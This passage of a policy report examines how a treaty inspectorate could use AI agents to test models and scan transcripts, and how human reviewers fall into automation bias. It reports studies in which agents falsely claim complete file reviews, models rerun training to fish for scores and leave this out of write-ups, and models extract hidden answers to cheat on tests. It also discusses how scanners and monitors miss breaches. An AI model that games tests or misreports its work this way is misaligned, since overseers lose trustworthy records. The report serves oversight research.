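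The choice of puzzle set had a larger effect on success than any other variable the participants tested. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. The cyber part covered only two openly released models, so these results may not hold for other models. If they do, the parties should spend more of their negotiating time on which tasks to include than on the settings for running them.

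It therefore matters who chooses the tasks and how they are scored. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates "framework authority", the power to set the rules, measures and scoring, from "content authority", the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within someone else's rules. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model, and the scoring used the leaders' tools. Machine judges were least reliable in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya wanted a larger role, and Canada, a rich country, didn't run models either.

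If an inspectorate divided the work in a similar way, an accused state could object that it had supplied tasks for a test in which its rivals had defined failure. Governments already treat testing methods as a matter of national interest. NIST, the American standards agency, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its AI centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Rivals can still discuss methods, at least unofficially. Academics and former officials from the United States, China and other countries spent nearly two years on a document about testing practices for military AI, according to CNAS (2024), an American think tank.

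### Whether agents should design the tests

Agents might design better tests than people do. They can write thousands of practice tasks, try each one, discard those that don't work and keep looking for weaknesses after a human team has run out of time. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) cites work by Perez and colleagues in which language models wrote test cases for other language models and exposed harmful behaviour that people had trouble finding by hand. As models gain abilities that their testers lack, human designers may no longer know what to look for.

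But a more accurate test can measure something the parties never agreed to. Suppose the agent discovers that models get into real companies most easily by emailing an employee and asking for a password reset. It replaces a third of the practice computers with simulated help desks, and the new scores predict real break-ins better than the old ones. A state could fairly object that it had accepted a ban on models that break into computers, and that a ban on persuasive models would be a different treaty. NIST describes a milder form of the same mismatch, in which people make claims about a model's mathematical reasoning when the test measured its accuracy on maths problems.

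The International Network warns that automating scoring favours abilities that a machine can score easily, so evaluators may end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they wanted to measure. For example, an agent told to produce a reliable test of break-ins might choose puzzles with one correct answer because they give consistent scores.

The dispute depends partly on how the parties wrote the clause. A ban on models that pose a serious danger to computer networks gives the inspectorate more freedom to improve its tests than a ban on a specified act. A fixed test also becomes outdated, and a state can prepare for it. The inspectorate could let agents propose changes at any time but apply them only to later models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did something similar, registering its method in March 2026 and committing to test models that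 companies had not yet released. Under such a scheme, if an agent found a serious danger outside the registered plan, the inspectorate could treat it as an anomaly and ask the state about it without issuing a finding.

### Moving expert effort to the start

The "Human-on-the-Bridge" proposal would give people control over test design without requiring them to review every run. Before testing begins, experts write reusable material, including scenarios meant to make an agent fail, the viewpoints from which machine judges score it, the evidence a score requires, and instructions for handling software failures. An automated system then runs the tests. In the earlier *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), the system can pick scenarios from its library by itself, and experts add their own when the library doesn't cover a specialised risk.

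Bousetouane tested the approach on agents for coding, financial advice and medical triage, in 470 runs with 23,500 agent turns. Five language models of different sizes served as evaluators. The clearest results came from comparing an agent's words with the record of its actions. In one set of 50 turns, a coding agent falsely claimed on 8 turns to have done something, such as logging a note. In another set of 50 turns, a financial agent had to log its substantive financial discussions, which occurred on 40 turns, but it called the logging tool only 10 times. The scores for qualities such as safety were less dependable because they varied by evaluator, with a median of 7.76 out of 10 from the smallest and 6.27 from the largest.

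This is evidence that automated tests can find such failures, but it doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because Bousetouane did not run the same tests without the expert material. He also did not compare the machine scores with human experts' scores, and he works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the software. The results suggest that an inspectorate would do best with clauses about events that a transcript can prove, such as a model obtaining a hidden string.

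Human-on-the-Bridge becomes cheaper than full human review once the number of runs exceeds the cost of expert preparation divided by the saving per run. For example, preparation might take 400 hours and human review 5 hours per run, while an automated run might cost the equivalent of half an hour. If one run in ten still needs human review, that adds an average of half an hour per run, so each run saves 4 hours and the method breaks even after 100 runs. An inspectorate might spend much more on preparation, since it would have to negotiate the material with governments and revise it as models changed. The formula also leaves out the cost of errors in the nine runs out of ten that nobody reviews.

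## Checking what the agents flag and what they miss

Even if the parties write the plan carefully, somebody has to check what happened in the runs, and the runs will produce far more text than people can read. Testing institutes already use language models for much of this reading. Nobody has yet used the institutes' methods to support a finding against a state, so their use by an inspectorate is still only a proposal.

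### Why people cannot read every run

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed a single run in which an AI agent tried to produce a machine-learning research paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The lead agent delegated 79 jobs to sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 10 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week about 16 weeks to read. The agents in this series of tests had six days, according to Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

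Shorter runs also add up to a lot of reading. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models attempted hacking puzzles. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If each were 10,000 words long, one person would need about two years to read them all.

A pass rate cannot replace reading transcripts, because it counts a refusal as a failure to solve the task. One of the nine models did not engage with the puzzle at all in at least 30% of its attempts. UK AISI's staff first noticed refusals when they read a sample of failed runs. They then counted messages and found a cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long, in which 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal. In an inspection, mistaking refusal for inability could clear a state whose model had only declined to take part.

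Inspectors can't rely on the agents' own reports alone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, all short enough for the models to handle. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, but agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. An evaluator agent that reports checking 10,000 transcripts may also have skipped some. An inspectorate can test that claim without a language model, as Smyth and colleagues did, by listing the files whose contents reached the agent.

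A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two leading models had to invent a better way to train a model. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results, and one described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". One write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and the other left them out. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves. A registered plan forbids this kind of rerun, but inspectors can enforce the plan only if they have a record of the agent's actions.

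### From the record to a label

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of UK AISI, METR, the American centre CAISI and other bodies, sets out a common procedure for reviewing transcripts. It begins with the purpose of the review and a searchable store of transcripts. Its worked example removes incomplete runs. An inspectorate should keep them, because an agent could otherwise abandon a run that was going badly and leave no trace of it.

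The store must also cover sub-agents, which is harder. In the 13-million-token run, Pilditch and colleagues found 922 records of one agent session reading a file that another had written. They couldn't establish the purpose of 558 of them, and their tool missed some commands and direct messages.

People then read a sample by hand to learn what problems to look for before building a scanner. The simplest scanners search for fixed words. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed refusals that were worded differently. They replaced the word search with a language model that sorted whole transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. In early trials, this scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions.

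CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, built a scanner to find cheating, which NIST says can occur even when a model breaks no explicit rule in its instructions. CAISI (2025) gives each reviewer model the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that test, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes a category for anything else. NIST reports that adding the intended solution made the scanner more reliable, presumably because it makes shortcuts easier to recognise. On a set of 40 hacking tasks, according to NIST, the scanner identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task with an answer it had found online and one in which o3 did.

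Three models review each transcript. For each kind of cheating they find, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of 5 or more. An average can hide one high score. If the three reviewers gave 9, 3 and 2, the average would be 4.7 and CAISI would not report the case, but it would report a case with three scores of 5. An inspectorate could also send a person every transcript that any reviewer scored at 8 or above, though this would produce more false alarms.

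The rule that sends cases to a human reviewer needs its own test. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one language model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule to each set-up that referred any answer with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. The rule would have referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. At those rates, 10,000 test runs would produce between 90 and 4,100 transcripts for review.

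Agreement between AI reviewers is also a poor guide to which cases a person can skip. On 191 questions, about one in six, all eight set-ups gave the same answer but the human coders had given a different one. A system that sent people only the cases where the set-ups disagreed would have left out all of these. The eight set-ups used the same model, so AI reviewers from different developers might share fewer errors, but they could still share some.

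A person reviewing a case needs to find the passage behind its label. Pilditch and colleagues built Transect, a free software package, to help with this. It lines up a run's events on a timeline, with one step for each message by the lead agent. Some of its scanners copy facts from the record, such as when a sub-agent started. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing. A reviewer can trace any label back to the original messages and see how often repeated judgements agreed.

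In the research run, a model labelled each of the lead agent's 580 messages five times, and all five labels matched for 81.7% of them. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and only comparison with something independent, such as expert labels, can show whether they are right. Just two messages were labelled as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the scanner may have missed them because it allowed only one main label per message. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. They also caution that Transect labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what the sub-agents did. They therefore leave the reviewer "responsible for judging what the evidence supports".

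### Stable judges that measure the wrong thing

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a judge model can be consistent and still often wrong. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service cases from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent can change the records of an airline or a shop. The benchmark scores a case by comparing the final records with the correct ones, while the judge model reads the conversation and the agent's actions and decides whether the case went well. When the judge assessed the same case twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of cases and passed 92.3% of the cases that the benchmark failed.

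Two people labelled 120 of the cases without seeing any automated score. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change when it should have made none, such as cancelling a booking that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. With the full transcript, the judge passed 10 of the 11, and when it also had the policy document it passed all 11. A much stronger model passed 6 without the policy. With it, the model caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 cases that the labellers considered entirely correct. An inspectorate using the first judge would miss real violations, and one using the stronger model with the policy would accuse many innocent states.

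A rule that used no language model did better on these 11 cases. It checked whether the task called for a change to the records and whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 and wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 correct cases. Because it checked nothing else, it missed 25 cases in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. An inspectorate could use such rules for events that leave a definite trace, such as a connection to a forbidden address, and use judge models for the rest.

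Im also examined a model that checked the agent's proposed changes before they took effect. To save space, the software gave the checker only the first 800 characters of each message. The checker rejected one legitimate change to an order five times, more than once because it could not confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950. A scanner may fail in the same way if its designers shorten long transcripts to fit its limits.

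The human labels were also open to dispute. Im and a second labeller at first agreed on compliance with the policy in 65% of cases. After they settled on a clearer definition and judged again, they agreed in 74%. If two careful people read the same rule differently in about a quarter of cases, the findings of an inspectorate that appoints one reviewer depend on who that reviewer is.

### Auditing with and without the record

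An inspectorate could also use an AI system to audit its evaluator agents' work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an auditor depends on the record of the work. DiscoveryAgent is an AI research system that saves each step, including the code and intermediate reports. The researchers took 50 claims from one of its projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the false ones. They did this with five different selections of claims.

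Each auditor received an F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its accusations that were correct. A perfect auditor scores 1. With access to the record, the strongest auditor scored 0.965, about the same as finding 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly accusing one true one. With only the report, the same auditor scored 0.268. Because half the claims were false, an auditor that called all 50 false would have scored 0.667. The auditor without the record therefore raised few correct objections. If it made no false accusations, it found about 4 of the 25 false claims.

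An inspector who received only a verdict from the confidential "evaluations bot" would be in much the same position as the auditor who had only the report, and would have little reason to be reassured by finding nothing wrong.

Auditors also missed errors when the record was complete but disorganized. The researchers repeated the test on two other AI research systems. In one, the report put the rate at which a classifier confused two rare types of star at 34%, when it was 43%. Only 5 of 9 auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output and not in the main results table. In the other, the report dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

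Queen and colleagues then gave people a research paper with planted errors and one hour to find them. Four people had the paper and its code. Another four also had the saved record and an audit agent they could question about it. The second group found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, and the first group 0.25. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 14 matched planted errors, compared with 1 of 21 for the first group. Some of the reports that didn't match may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

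Each group had four people, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The second group had two advantages, the record and the agent, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Part of the gain came from people who argued with the agent. One participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the agent's claim of an error, and the agent withdrew the claim. In both experiments the researchers altered the report but not the record. This kind of audit would fail if a state or a model under test could alter the record.

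### False alarms and misses in 10,000 runs

Suppose evaluator agents complete 10,000 runs, and in 20 of them the model under test does something the agreement forbids. A scanner detects 90% of these breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980 runs. It will flag 18 real breaches and about 200 runs without one. A person who opens all of the roughly 218 flagged transcripts will find that about 11 in 12 are false alarms.

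Most flags are false alarms because there are 499 harmless runs for each breach. Raising detection to 99% would add only about two true flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would leave 18 true flags and 20 false ones, so almost half would be real. The high score in the DiscoveryAgent experiment does not carry over here, because half of the claims in that experiment were false. The scanner in this example, which detects 90% of breaches, would have an F1 of only 0.15. Reviewers may also grow careless after dozens of false alarms, or trust the scanner's label too readily.

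The two missed breaches are among the 9,782 runs that the scanner did not flag. If an inspectorate read a random sample of 300 of these runs, it would have only about a 6% chance of finding either breach. If it found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged runs contained a breach, because at a rate of 1% the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. But 1% of 9,782 is almost 100 runs, five times the actual number of breaches.

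The next table gives the same calculation for larger samples, assuming that a person needs half an hour for each transcript.

| Unflagged runs read, all clean | Share of unflagged runs that could still be breaches | Missed breaches still plausible | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 96 | 150 hours |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 28 | 500 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.08% | About 8 | 1,500 hours |

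Even the largest sample would leave the possibility of as many as 8 unknown breaches beside the 18 known ones, so it could not show that the scanner had caught a large majority of them. Random samples reveal a scanner that fails badly, such as one that never recognises refusals in Arabic, but measuring rare misses this way takes very large samples.

Inspectors can measure misses with less work by staging breaches. They could add 100 transcripts containing known breaches to the runs without marking them. If the scanner flagged 90, its detection rate for breaches of that kind would probably lie between 82% and 95%. Smyth and colleagues and Queen and colleagues both relied on planted errors for this reason, and Dubois and colleagues suggest synthetic examples when a category is rare. But people can stage only the breaches they have thought of, and a model that hides its conduct may behave in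 ways nobody staged.

### What a person must review

A person should first read the decisive part of every run that a finding counts against the state, whether or not the scanner flagged it. In the invented plan, a finding requires the model to break into at least 29 of 100 practice computers. If the model broke into exactly 29 and one success came from a leftover file, the true count is 28 and the result is inconclusive. A scanner with a 10% miss rate could overlook that file. Reading 29 break-ins takes much less work than reading all 1,000 attempts that the plan allows.

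People must also decide what each flag means when the answer could change the result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. If a treaty had set a limit of 50 hours, whether the state exceeded it would have depended on how flagged runs were counted. The parties can agree on a counting rule in advance, but a person still has to judge whether a given run was cheating.

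Sometimes a flag is caused by a faulty test. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. It based the estimate on a human-supervised review by agents and a separate round of human annotation. A reviewer who only asks whether the model misbehaved would miss a broken task, so each flag needs a check of the task as well as the transcript.

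A person should also read a random sample of the runs that nobody flagged, including runs that the model failed. The inspectorate should draw the sample itself, because an evaluator agent that chose which of its own runs to show could leave out the awkward ones. Dubois and colleagues also recommend choosing some runs deliberately, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that ended near a limit, and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The inspectorate should keep these separate from the random sample, because hand-picked runs can't be used to make estimates about the rest.

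Finally, people have to check the scanner. Dubois and colleagues advise having human raters label a validation set without seeing the scanner's answers, including unflagged cases in that set, and having several raters label anything subjective. They also advise repeating the validation whenever the underlying language model changes. Otherwise, an inspectorate that replaced its judge model mid-year would be comparing states using two different measures.

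With the invented numbers, one person would need about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the 218 flagged transcripts and a random sample of 300. Reading all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours. These estimates assume half an hour per transcript, which suits a short hacking attempt. For a run like the 13-million-token one, a reviewer could read only the passages selected by a tool such as Transect and some chosen at random.

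## Why expert reviewers accept wrong machine findings

Reading flagged transcripts protects an accused state only if the reader will disagree with the flags when they are wrong. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes, even when they are experts with contrary evidence in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

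An inspector would make a commission error if she signed a finding of a break-in when the model had only read a leftover file. She would make an omission error if she read a transcript that the scanner had cleared and missed a real break-in. The experiments tested students, doctors and teachers, not people who review AI evaluations, so any lesson for an inspectorate is drawn by analogy.

### Cockpit experiments and three proposed causes

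Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They steered, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students with the aid followed it 3.92 times on average. They still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid. Using agents could therefore improve an inspectorate's average accuracy while also leading its staff to make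 errors they would rarely make alone.

Researchers have proposed three main causes. People may pay less attention because they expect the machine to alert them, trust the machine more than other evidence, or feel that it shares responsibility for the result. Simple overconfidence in the machine doesn't fit Skitka's results well, because her students put the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was 94%, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who ran tests with pilots in airline-type cockpits, describe the machine's cues as a shortcut that replaces a careful search for information, and people can take a shortcut without trusting it much.

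### Doctors and teachers given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

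Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect on the three with faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the faulty advice lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the cases it affected.

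The trial had no group without AI, so part of that difference arose because correct advice helped the other doctors. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the problem, only that 20 hours of it did not eliminate the problem.

A machine can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms. Six weeks later the readers read them again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI missed the cancer and another 14 in which it marked something harmless.

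On images where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%, or from about 10 of the 14 cancers to 5 or 6. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked around these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Reduced attention may be part of the cause, but a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detected cancers. Some readers may have seen the suspicious area and assumed it was harmless because the AI hadn't flagged it.

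The false marks did much less damage. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these healthy cases with the AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they worked alone, but only two wrongly marked with three false prompts on the screen.

With the AI, the readers sent fewer women for further tests, whether or not the women had cancer. A general shift towards clearing cases may explain part of both results, because all the readers used the AI in the second round and nobody read the cases twice without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the study used one company's software and that the readers had little experience with AI.

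False alerts have swayed experts in other studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

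Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries on brain scans. On cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without it. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so chance may account for some of the contrast with Dratsch's results. The form of the advice may also matter, because the AI marked a place on the scan that an expert could examine, while Dratsch's radiologists received a suggested rating for the whole image.

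In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the influence of a machine from the influence of any second opinion. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

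When the given mark was too low, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if they were told it came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they were told it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the extra error at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the given mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Most of the error had nothing to do with AI, since teachers who believed a colleague had given the low mark were still off by an average of almost half the original three points.

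The researchers think that teachers accepted harsh marks from the algorithm because harshness made it seem competent. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded the work, and on average the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague.

Inspectors may be less likely to correct a wrong draft finding against a state if a machine produced it, as teachers were with harsh marks in the experiment. They may also miss problems in a transcript that no scanner flagged, as experts in the mammogram study missed cancers without a prompt that they had found on their own. An inspectorate would need to guard against both errors, and a warning to be sceptical of alerts would address only the first.

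### People with AI compared with either alone

These experiments used many deliberate or selected errors, so they show how people respond when the machine is wrong, not whether people do better with a machine overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by an average g of 0.53, where g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it.

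In 171 of the results, the researchers could also compare the combination with AI working alone. The combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Adding a reviewer to a strong AI system may therefore worsen its results, if the reviewer rejects correct answers or spends effort in the wrong place. This average comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight that differed most from the rest.

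An inspectorate could not simply choose whichever of the human or the AI performs better. Vaccaro and colleagues identify the better performer after the experiment, by scoring both against known answers, and an inspectorate would often not know the answers. It would also want a person to be responsible for each finding, which the scores don't measure. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that human review makes an automated finding more accurate.

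Combinations of people and AI did better where they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory, because experiments with divided work may also have differed in other ways. An inspectorate could let agents count successes and search transcripts while people decide whether a task was fair. But nobody may then check the agents' part, in which case every error in it would pass through.

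AI agents found the papers for the meta-analysis and extracted the numbers, and people checked small samples. An auditing agent from another company's model family checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. With a clean sample of that size, up to 10% of papers could still contain such an error.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, studied a task closer to an inspector's, checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. Teams led by AI succeeded only 37% of the time, and researchers with AI assistance did no better than researchers without it. The teams used weaker models than today's, so the 37% is probably out of date. The lack of any gain from AI assistance fits the wider pattern.

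One reason for the shortfall is that people give too little weight to good advice and also put in less effort themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, but also tried less hard when the AI appeared confident.

### How many wrong findings would pass

The rate at which officials sign wrong findings is the agents' error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers miss. Suppose agents draft 200 findings a year and 5% are wrong. If reviewers miss 36% of those, the rate is 0.05 × 0.36 = 1.8%, or about 3.6 wrong findings a year.

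The 36% comes from an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings one step up or down the scale. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings. The table also uses 65%, the share of the aid's wrong instructions that students followed in Skitka's simulator, and 18%, the rate for Pesapane's radiologists when they had heat maps. The tasks differed, so the table shows only how the two rates interact.

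| Agents' error rate | Wrong drafts among 200 | Share that reviewers fail to catch | Wrong findings signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 36% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 2 | 36% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 2 | 65% | 1.3 |

Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully, so the share of mistakes they miss could rise as the agents improve. With 200 drafts, a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1% would still reduce the number of wrong findings signed, because even reviewers who approved everything would sign only two. But an inspectorate with better and cheaper agents might produce more drafts. If it produced 1,000, and 1% were wrong and reviewers missed 65% of those, they would sign 6.5 wrong findings, more than in the original example.

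Omission errors also weaken the random samples that inspectors would use to look for missed breaches. The earlier estimate, that there could be almost 100 missed breaches even if inspectors find none in a sample of 300 transcripts, assumed that a reader notices every breach. If readers who know that the scanner cleared a transcript notice only 39% of breaches, the rate in the mammogram study, there could be as many as 250.

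### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If one reviewer misses 36% of wrong drafts, adding a second would cut that to 13% (0.36 × 0.36) only if their mistakes were independent. That is unlikely when both see the agent's verdict. If the agent persuades one reviewer of a wrong verdict by quoting a suggestive passage or stating high confidence, it will probably persuade the other too.

Suppose a third of the wrong drafts are persuasive, and each reviewer misses 90% of these but only 9% of the others. Each reviewer still misses 36% overall. Together they miss 81% of the persuasive drafts and almost none of the rest, so adding the second reviewer reduces the overall miss rate from 36% to about 28%, rather than to the 13% expected from multiplying 36% by 36%.

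Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated cockpit to test whether two-person crews catch more of an automated aid's errors than people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Inspectors in separate offices may do better than crew members sitting side by side, but their judgements won't be independent if they read the same verdict and the same selected passages. A manager who approves the finding next would also know that two colleagues had already agreed with the machine.

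### Judging first and hiding the verdict

Inspectors could record their own judgement before they see the agent's, but this barely helped radiologists in Pesapane's experiment. Those who had rated a mammogram first still changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (34%), compared with 36% when the AI's rating came first.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found more resistance to AI advice when they reanalysed over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People kept a correct judgement 80% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and a wrong one 66% of the time when the AI contradicted it and was right. People who judge first may thus become more stubborn without getting much better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Pesapane's radiologists may have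 given way more easily because they had to move only one step on a scale, whereas most people in Berger's datasets had to reverse a yes or no.

Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's verdict from the reviewer instead. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

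If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the final answer is correct with probability pa + p²(1 − a) + pa(1 − p). The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one is right and the tie-breaker sides with them. With p = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the total is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 92.8%, compared with 80% for one person alone and 90% for the AI alone.

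On the ten datasets, the method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The researchers calculated this by combining judgements people had already made, so they haven't yet shown how the method works in a real office. The method needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The average hides a problem for an inspectorate, because the method was 11.9 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, so it was more accurate overall. When the AI had wrongly contradicted the first person, the tie-breaker sided against it only 47% of the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so hiding the verdict prevents people from copying the AI's mistakes but can't stop them from making the same ones.

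An inspectorate cares more about wrong accusations than about average accuracy, so it would need a stricter rule. Under one proposal, a draft finding against a state would go forward only if two inspectors reached the same conclusion without seeing the agent's verdict or each other's. Inspectors would then reject more correct findings too, but those cases could be tested again. The agent would still choose many of the passages that inspectors read, and an inspector who receives only flagged transcripts can infer the scanner's verdict. To hide that verdict in the earlier example, the inspectorate could mix the 218 flagged transcripts with the 300 from the random sample and remove the labels.

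The method also depends on people who can do the task unaided. In the hotel-review dataset, people detected fake reviews only 51% of the time, about chance. Some forms of AI advice with explanations worked better there than hiding the AI's verdict. Inspectors who had lost their testing skills through disuse would make poor tie-breakers.

### Explanations, training and planted errors

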